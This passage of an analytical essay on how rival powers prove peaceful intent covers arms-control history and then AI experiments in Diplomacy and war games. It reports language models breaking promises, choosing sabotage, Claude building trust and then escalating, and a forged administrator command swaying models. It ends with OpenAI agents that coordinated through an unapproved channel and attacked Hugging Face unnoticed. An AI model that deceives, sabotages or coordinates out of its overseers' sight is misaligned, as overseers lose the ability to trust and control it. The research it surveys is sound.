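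The two countries settled in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and an American-led consortium would provide two modern reactors costing about 4 billion dollars. Inspectors would have to wait at least five to seven years to see the suspected waste stores. Critics said the deal rewarded North Korea for stopping something it should never have started. Fischer concluded that the United States could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium already existed, but not the production of more. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

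### Soviet tanks leave eastern Europe

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years, and he asked for nothing in return. The excerpts in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988) include a promise to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and to cut Soviet forces in those countries by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks.

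When Gorbachev announced troop cuts in 1988, Fred Iklé, a former senior Pentagon official, told the Los Angeles Times, "This isn't hard evidence yet. This is a speech." The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that Moscow was running short of recruits anyway and might cut only construction brigades. A deceiver could have made those cuts without giving up much military strength. But Iklé also said that he would change his mind if units left and equipment was dismantled.

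The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified documents, found similar doubts inside the American government. Two weeks before the speech, intelligence analysts warned that Moscow might try to pass off a reorganisation as a reduction. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the next president, George H. W. Bush, thought the speech was largely rhetoric and that an early summit would weaken Western resolve.

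Ten months later, the National Intelligence Council (1989) judged that "the Soviet withdrawal is real". Roughly halfway through the withdrawal period, about half the promised units and equipment had left eastern Europe. The council also noticed some differences from what the Soviets had said, such as artillery battalions in the remaining divisions growing from 18 guns to 24. But it did not think Moscow would endanger a wider agreement for small advantages that the West would almost certainly discover quickly.

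The withdrawal was more convincing than the speech because an attack on western Europe would have needed those tanks. Kydd's theory of reassurance describes this kind of concession. The withdrawal also gave some protection against a change of leadership. When hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, many of the tanks had already gone, so even a successful coup could not have restored the old threat at once.

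The Archive blames American caution for the loss of at least a year of dramatic arms reductions. The United States did not sign the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until 1991. The criticism seems partly fair, because American officials could have tested Gorbachev's offers sooner by negotiating over them, though they could not have known in January what they knew in October. Gorbachev was also hiding how much his country spent on its military, though not a plan to attack. In November 1988 he told the Politburo that his new foreign policy would "go to hell" if the world learned the figure.

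Inspectors had a much larger role in the missile treaty Gorbachev had signed with Ronald Reagan in December 1987. It banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) records that the Soviet side destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could inspect the other at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, and could keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one missile plant. Over 13 years the Americans carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540. In the view of the American ambassador Jack Matlock, reported by History News Network, Moscow's new position on verification became a symbol of the growing trust.

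The INF Treaty's ban on missiles was permanent, but the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. By then both countries had different leaders, so Gorbachev's sincerity in 1987 offered little reassurance.

### South Africa's old records

South Africa had to prove that it no longer had nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six weapons and an unfinished seventh in February 1990, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and inspectors began checking its nuclear material that November. De Klerk did not announce that the weapons had existed until 24 March 1993, according to *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). The IAEA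 then added nuclear weapons experts to its team. It had never before needed to verify that a country had dismantled nuclear explosives, according to *South Africa* (2023), an archived briefing written during the inspections.

South Africa's government said it had destroyed all the weapons' components, along with the drawings and computer software. This helped stop the designs from spreading, but it also removed evidence. South African History Online notes that the missing records made the accounting harder, although officials gave the IAEA thousands of other pages. In recollections published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, inspectors say staff had kept 15 years of operating records that the rules required them to throw away. Without these records, the inspectors say, they could not have judged whether South Africa had declared all the material it had produced.

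They also checked that the records were not forgeries. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated the paper and ink, and all reached the same result. To fake such evidence, South Africa would have needed 15 years of consistent figures on paper of the right age. The IAEA confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994, seventeen months after de Klerk's announcement.

An honest government therefore came close to destroying the evidence of its honesty. A peaceful A might need to keep detailed records long before anyone asks for them. Nobody can date digital training logs by their ink, which is one reason to let outsiders record fingerprints of the data as it is produced. South Africa's proof also covered only nuclear weapons, since nobody outside the country verified the end of its chemical and biological programmes.

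### Why few believed Iraq

Before the American-led invasion of 2003, Iraq denied having weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological weapons), and its denials were true in substance. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry quotes the conclusion of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, that Iraq's capability for such weapons was "essentially destroyed in 1991".

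But Iraq had lied about such weapons before. The IAEA had inspected the country for years without detecting its secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had also made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and, by its own account, had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready for use at the end of 1990. Iraqi officials claimed to have ended the biological programme in 1991, but UN inspectors believed Iraq had actively preserved the capability until 1995. Davis wrote in 1999 that the inspectors still had no confidence that Iraq had stopped.

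A government's record of lying could make a clean inspection far less useful to it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding any hidden weapons, and they find none. Rivals who had put the chance of hidden weapons at 20 percent should lower it to 11 percent. Rivals who had put it at 90 percent because the government had lied before should lower it only to 82 percent. If the country's skill at hiding things makes these distrustful rivals think that inspectors would succeed just one time in five, they should still put it at 88 percent.

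Iraq could not easily repair its reputation by confessing, either. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that further revelations made other countries unlikely to lift their sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. The leadership also had trouble controlling its own officials.

Its ruler, Saddam Hussein, was also addressing two audiences. RFE/RL reports that he deliberately left it unclear whether he had such weapons, mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002. In a world of three blocs, a leader that wanted to look harmless to B and dangerous to C could face the same conflict.

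Saddam's enemies were wrong to think he had weapons of mass destruction, but they had better grounds for distrusting his aims. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted to rebuild his ability to make them once sanctions ended, though it found no formal written plan. A weapons search could therefore have confirmed that he was telling the truth about what he had without showing that his intentions could be trusted.

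Better proof might not have prevented the war. Scholars writing on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, argue that the United States mainly wanted to stop a large shift of power towards Iraq, which it suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes a rival school whose members think the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case the weapons were not the main issue.

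### What decided whether the truth came out

| Case | Was the reassurance true? | Did rivals believe it? | Could inspectors check it? | What settled the question | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, from 1933 | No | Enough to wait | No | Occupation of Prague | Nearly 6 years |
| Soviet germ weapons, from 1972 | No | At first, with growing doubts | Not until 1991 | A defector | 17 years |
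| North Korea, 1992 | No | Not for long | Yes, at declared sites | Laboratory tests | Under a year |
| Soviet missiles, 1987 | Yes, at the time | Yes | Yes | Destruction under inspection | 3 years |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Yes | Only after months | No, but others could watch | Visible withdrawals | 10 months |
| South Africa, 1993 | Yes | Yes, after checks | Yes | Old operating records | 17 months |
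| Iraq, from 1991 | About weapons, yes | No | Yes, with interruptions | Search after the invasion | 12 years |

North Korea had to hand over samples, and its false declaration failed much sooner than the lies of Germany and the Soviet Union, which nobody had a right to inspect. But inspections do not always work. Before 1991 inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The IAEA then strengthened its methods, and in North Korea it had better laboratory techniques and American satellite pictures.

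Rivals also had reasons to believe or disbelieve that had little to do with the evidence. Britain and France dreaded another war, and in 1990 Western governments wanted to keep Gorbachev in office. Most of the world greeted the North Korean deal with relief. In December 1988, by contrast, senior Italian officials complained to an American envoy that Gorbachev was making the public feel safer, which would make defence spending harder to maintain.

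Defectors can reveal what satellites miss, but it may be a long time before anyone defects, and those who do can be mistaken. Experts disagree about the Soviet arsenal even after the defections. Davis writes that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads were ready before 1985. CISSM says that no such missile existed and that American intelligence does not believe one did. It also disputes part of what a later defector, Ken Alibek, claimed about the missile work.

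Catching a deceiver did not always lead to punishment. Western governments responded to Pasechnik's defection with quiet diplomacy, and North Korea obtained a deal after it was caught. Both responses were understandable, since tougher ones might have weakened a useful partner in the first case or started a war in the second. A power-maximizing leader could expect similar caution. The earlier threshold for deterrence, a 57 percent chance of detection, assumed that B and C would stop A whenever they caught it. If they would act on only half of their discoveries, and A could otherwise carry on, even certain detection would not deter A.

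### The cases that history leaves out

These seven cases are not a random sample. Historians know about them because they were important or somebody got caught, and a deception that nobody discovers looks like a kept promise. If 30 of every 100 promises were false and half of the false ones eventually came to light, the record would show 15 lies and 85 seemingly kept promises, 15 of which were also lies. Without Pasechnik and the Soviet collapse, some people might still cite the 1972 convention as a success. Honest promises that cause no trouble also attract little study, which biases the record in the opposite direction.

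None of these deceivers gained a decisive strategic advantage either. Germany conquered much of Europe but lost the war. CISSM still lists the Soviet military's plans for its germ weapons as an unresolved question. North Korea's bombs may deter an attack, but they do not let it rule its neighbours. In every case the rivals survived long enough to learn the truth and respond. Of the checks in the table, only the North Korean laboratory tests and the watch on Soviet tanks would have been quick enough if A's lead could become decisive within a year.

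## What experiments with human and AI players show

Historians usually have to infer whether a leader meant his promise of peace, but experimenters can ask players whether each message is a lie and can run the same game many times. Several recent experiments use the board game Diplomacy or games designed for the research, and many of the players are AI systems.

### Why researchers use Diplomacy

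In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players talk in private, then simultaneously reveal the orders for their armies and fleets. They are free to break their promises. The powers start out roughly equal, so players need allies to get ahead, but alliances eventually fall apart because each player wants to win alone. If France promises to leave Germany's border alone, Germany has to decide whether to move its armies elsewhere before it knows whether France will keep its promise.

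Diplomacy is simpler than the race between A, B and C in two respects. Every army is visible on the board, so players can hide their plans but not their strength. Every player also wants to take over, and the others know it, so the game can't test whether an ambitious player could pass as peaceful or whether a peaceful one could prove its intentions. It can still show how often ambitious players keep their word and how well the others spot a lie.

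### Cicero was more honest than people and less trusted

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves. In an online Diplomacy league it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Cicero based its messages on the moves it was planning, so it generally told other players what it intended at the time, though newspapers credited it with a talent for trickery. It could change its plan afterwards without telling anyone.

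*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined Cicero's honesty in 24 new games. Two to four people played in each game, and Cicero played the remaining powers. The researchers told the people beforehand that they would face a machine. The human players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. A program also compared the moves that players promised with the orders they gave.

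Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5 percent of their messages to one another. Yet people thought 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people.

The rates of broken commitments are rough because the program was right only about half the time when it flagged one, and it could not recognise the betrayal of a general alliance. The gap in trust is clearer, but players may have distrusted Cicero either because it was a machine, which most could recognise by the end, or because it was beating them. They also admitted to lying to it more often. They reported 273 lies to Cicero, about 5 percent of their messages to it, and 45 lies to other people, about 2 percent of their messages to them.

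People also mostly suspected the wrong messages. They flagged 162 messages from other people as lies, but only five were lies by the senders' own account. They missed the other 40 lies.

This suspicion did not stop Cicero, because Cicero did not depend on being believed. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, too small an effect to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. People succeeded in 21 percent of their attempts to persuade one another, and Cicero succeeded in 11 percent of its attempts to persuade them. Cicero's victories are therefore poor evidence that deception works, and look more like Tom Davidson's scenario, in which a leader outgrows its rivals without breaking a promise.

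### Spotting an offer that is too good to be true

Many of the same researchers then built a lie detector for the game. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a deceptive offer has a recognisable pattern of gains and losses. In their example, Austria asks its ally Italy to help defend Serbia against Turkey. Austria really wants Italy out of the way so that it can seize Trieste. The detector uses Cicero's estimates of how good each position is to calculate three quantities:

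- The *bait* is what Italy gains by accepting if Austria keeps its word.
- The *switch* is what Italy loses, after accepting, if Austria cheats instead of keeping its word.
- The *edge* is what a cheating Austria gains from Italy's acceptance.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of the messages as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were lies, was 95 percent, but it caught only 24 percent of the lies.

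For comparison, they asked a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge the messages. It caught 55 percent of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages, and its precision (the share of flagged messages that were lies) was 9.5 percent. Flagging messages at random would have given a precision of about 8 percent, because 8 percent of the messages were lies. The human players in the original games had a precision of 25 percent and caught 20 percent of the lies. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current models could do. The detector's precision fell to 73 percent on a much larger collection of games, where human reviewers checked its alarms against the players' orders.

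B and C would have trouble using such a detector on A. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no specific proposal that it could evaluate, and neither does "we will never use our lead against you." Using the detector also requires knowing what each outcome is worth to the other side. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, waiting offers B and C a bait of 20 and exposes them to a switch of 60. The edge is 70 for a power-maximizing leader, but a peaceful leader would have no such gain because it does not want a takeover. A program can calculate the edge in Diplomacy because everyone wants the same thing. B and C could calculate it only if they already knew A's type, which is what they are trying to find out.

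The detector's one false alarm came when Germany made Russia an offer and kept its promise, although it could have profited in the short term by betraying Russia. The detector had correctly identified a temptation, and a peaceful leader with a large advantage would look much the same to it.

### Promises between language models

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models with no special training play the full game. The model under study always played France, and in the standard set-up copies of a smaller model played the other six powers. To measure reliability, the researchers followed four models through eight games each. One AI judge identified France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders.

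The models broke between 35 percent of their promises (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 percent (Kimi K2). These figures are not comparable with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages, including the many that contain no promise. The rate depended heavily on the kind of promise:

| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
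| Defence, including non-aggression pacts | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| To join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| To support another player's units | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would limit their freedom most. Mistakes in play probably account for part of the difference. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and in the researchers' tests the game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid. A model that makes mistakes will often fail to deliver promised support, but it can keep a promise not to attack, like A's promise to B and C, by doing nothing. However, Kimi K2 broke about half of its defensive promises, which is hard to explain by mistakes alone.

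Relations usually worsened as a player's army grew, whatever it had promised, but OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others while building a large force. The researchers suspected that these good relations held o3 back, so they ran the game again without negotiation. o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1. If the researchers are right, o3's own assurances restrained it a little, even in a game that only one player can win.

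The researchers also tested how a distrusted power might win others over. All six rivals regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of messages to change their minds. In 20 trials of each method, lies and apologies worked noticeably more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A forged command from an administrator shifted loyalties more than twice as far as the next best method. This is a warning for anyone who plans to let AI systems negotiate, but a single small model, Mistral Small, played all the rivals, and other models may be harder to fool.

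### Choosing in secret whether to betray

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question about A, because its players can choose to be peaceful. The researchers ran more than 1,000 games with twelve language models, five to a game. At the start of each of three missions, every player secretly chose to cooperate or to sabotage. The players then put cards into a shared pile, which hid who had played what, and discussed the result. At the end, the cooperators could accuse someone. Saboteurs earned a bonus if they did enough damage and escaped accusation.

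The card game's rules made pooling possible, because a saboteur could pass off harmful cards as bad luck. Even five cooperators playing perfectly would have to play three harmful cards in about 9 percent of missions, and three were enough for a lone saboteur to earn the bonus.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 20 percent. The other ten models ranged from 53 to 89 percent, so all twelve sometimes chose sabotage. When Claude did, it was the most successful saboteur, winning nearly half of those games. A model that is usually honest may therefore still be good at deceiving.

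Models that were better at identifying saboteurs also tended to be better at sabotage. If B and C use an AI system to judge A's promises, they will want one that is good at detecting lies, but such a system may also be good at lying to them. In most models, successful deception consisted mainly of steering the discussion or blaming others, with few outright falsehoods, so checking whether statements were true would not have exposed it.

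The researchers also tested versions of four model families with the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose sabotage much more often, but the altered models were worse at achieving their aims. All the models in LieCraft date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out the strongest ones of the time because of cost.

### Keeping one's word until the stakes rise

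*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more serious setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's announcement until the turn was over, so an announcement could mislead an opponent only by adding to a record that the opponent would rely on later.

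Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their announcements in 72 to 75 percent of turns, and Gemini's did in half. Only Claude clearly followed its announcements when the stakes were low and departed from them when the stakes were high. On Payne's scale, nuclear posturing counts as 175 and the first battlefield use of nuclear weapons as 450.

| Severity of Claude's action | As announced | Milder than announced | Harsher than announced |
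|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne concludes that Claude was deliberately building trust to exploit it, and notes that its opponents never adjusted, although they could see the pattern in their records. The table does not quite prove that Claude did this deliberately, because he seems to have sorted the turns by what Claude did, not by what it had announced. A turn on which Claude announced something mild and then did something drastic counts as high-stakes, while an empty threat counts as low-stakes. This sorting would produce some of the pattern even if Claude had no plan. But the fall from 84 to 27 percent is large, and a rival that judged Claude by its conduct in minor disputes would have been badly misled.

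GPT-5.2 misled its opponents in a different way. In games without a deadline, it announced restraint and practised it, and it lost every such game against the other two models. They expected it to hold back, so they pushed harder. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it kept to conventional fighting and threats until turn 19, often doing less than it announced. It then announced and ordered a nuclear campaign against military targets, which a rule that simulates accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini, which could not yet see the announcement, had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 so rarely followed through.

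GPT-5.2 told the truth on that last turn, and nothing in the game establishes that its earlier restraint was a trick. Its behaviour changed when holding back would have meant certain defeat. This makes a bloc's past conduct a less reliable guide to its future conduct, because a race for a decisive lead also has something like a deadline. B and C might be patient for years and then act drastically once they believe time is running out.

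The open-ended games raise a difficulty for peaceful leaders too, because GPT-5.2's opponents took advantage of its restraint. Earlier sections mostly assumed that rivals who believe in A's restraint will leave A alone. But if A proved beyond doubt that it would never use force, rivals might make demands that they would not make of a less trusted leader. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, however, the two went 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. Two copies of Claude, which also found each other credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished the game on turn 7. The players' expectations of what the other would do mattered more than whether they believed each other.

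These findings are tentative because they come from only 21 games. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. More capable models, which may behave differently, have since replaced the three tested.

### How the rules shape the behaviour

All these games reward betrayal. In the nuclear game one side is always the aggressor, and in some scenarios the model is told that the opportunity may not come again, so a model that attacks is partly following instructions. Small changes in wording can have large effects. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their instructions to urge attack, Mistral Small's share of orders to stay put fell from 59 to 24 percent, and another small model won nine games out of ten instead of three.

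The story around the rules also affects how models play. Olson and colleagues gave LieCraft ten different settings with the same mechanics. Qwen2.5 cooperated in 12 percent of missions in a fantasy adventure and in 95 percent when it played an insurance company's staff. Models may behave better when a situation looks real, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemma 3 27B cooperated every time in the insurance setting and only 12 percent of the time as a police officer. B would learn little about A's systems by watching them play, since A's rulers can give them different instructions the next day.

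The players also have little to lose. A reputation lasts only until the game ends, and afterwards nobody has to live beside a rival they cheated. The games have no inspectors, courts, parliaments or defectors, and no player can post a bond that it would forfeit by attacking. The experiments therefore test non-binding talk and short records of good conduct, and leave out most of the measures a peaceful leader could use to reassure rivals.

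People may also behave differently from language models. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which national security experts and language models handled the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected them. Role-play exercises such as Intelligence Rising, in which people play the leaders of governments and companies racing to build AI, come closer to the situation of A, B and C. But they are better suited to exploring how a race might unfold than to measuring how often players keep their promises.

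### Agents that worked together unnoticed

One relevant case comes from a test of AI agents' hacking skills rather than a game between rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in the test attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice at the time. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that they had exchanged messages through a channel nobody had approved and that many of them had joined the attack.

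This is better evidence than any game provides that AI agents can coordinate without the people they work for knowing. But these agents all belonged to one company and had the same task, so it is weaker evidence that the AI systems of rival blocs would conspire, as some fear they might if they had to guarantee a treaty.
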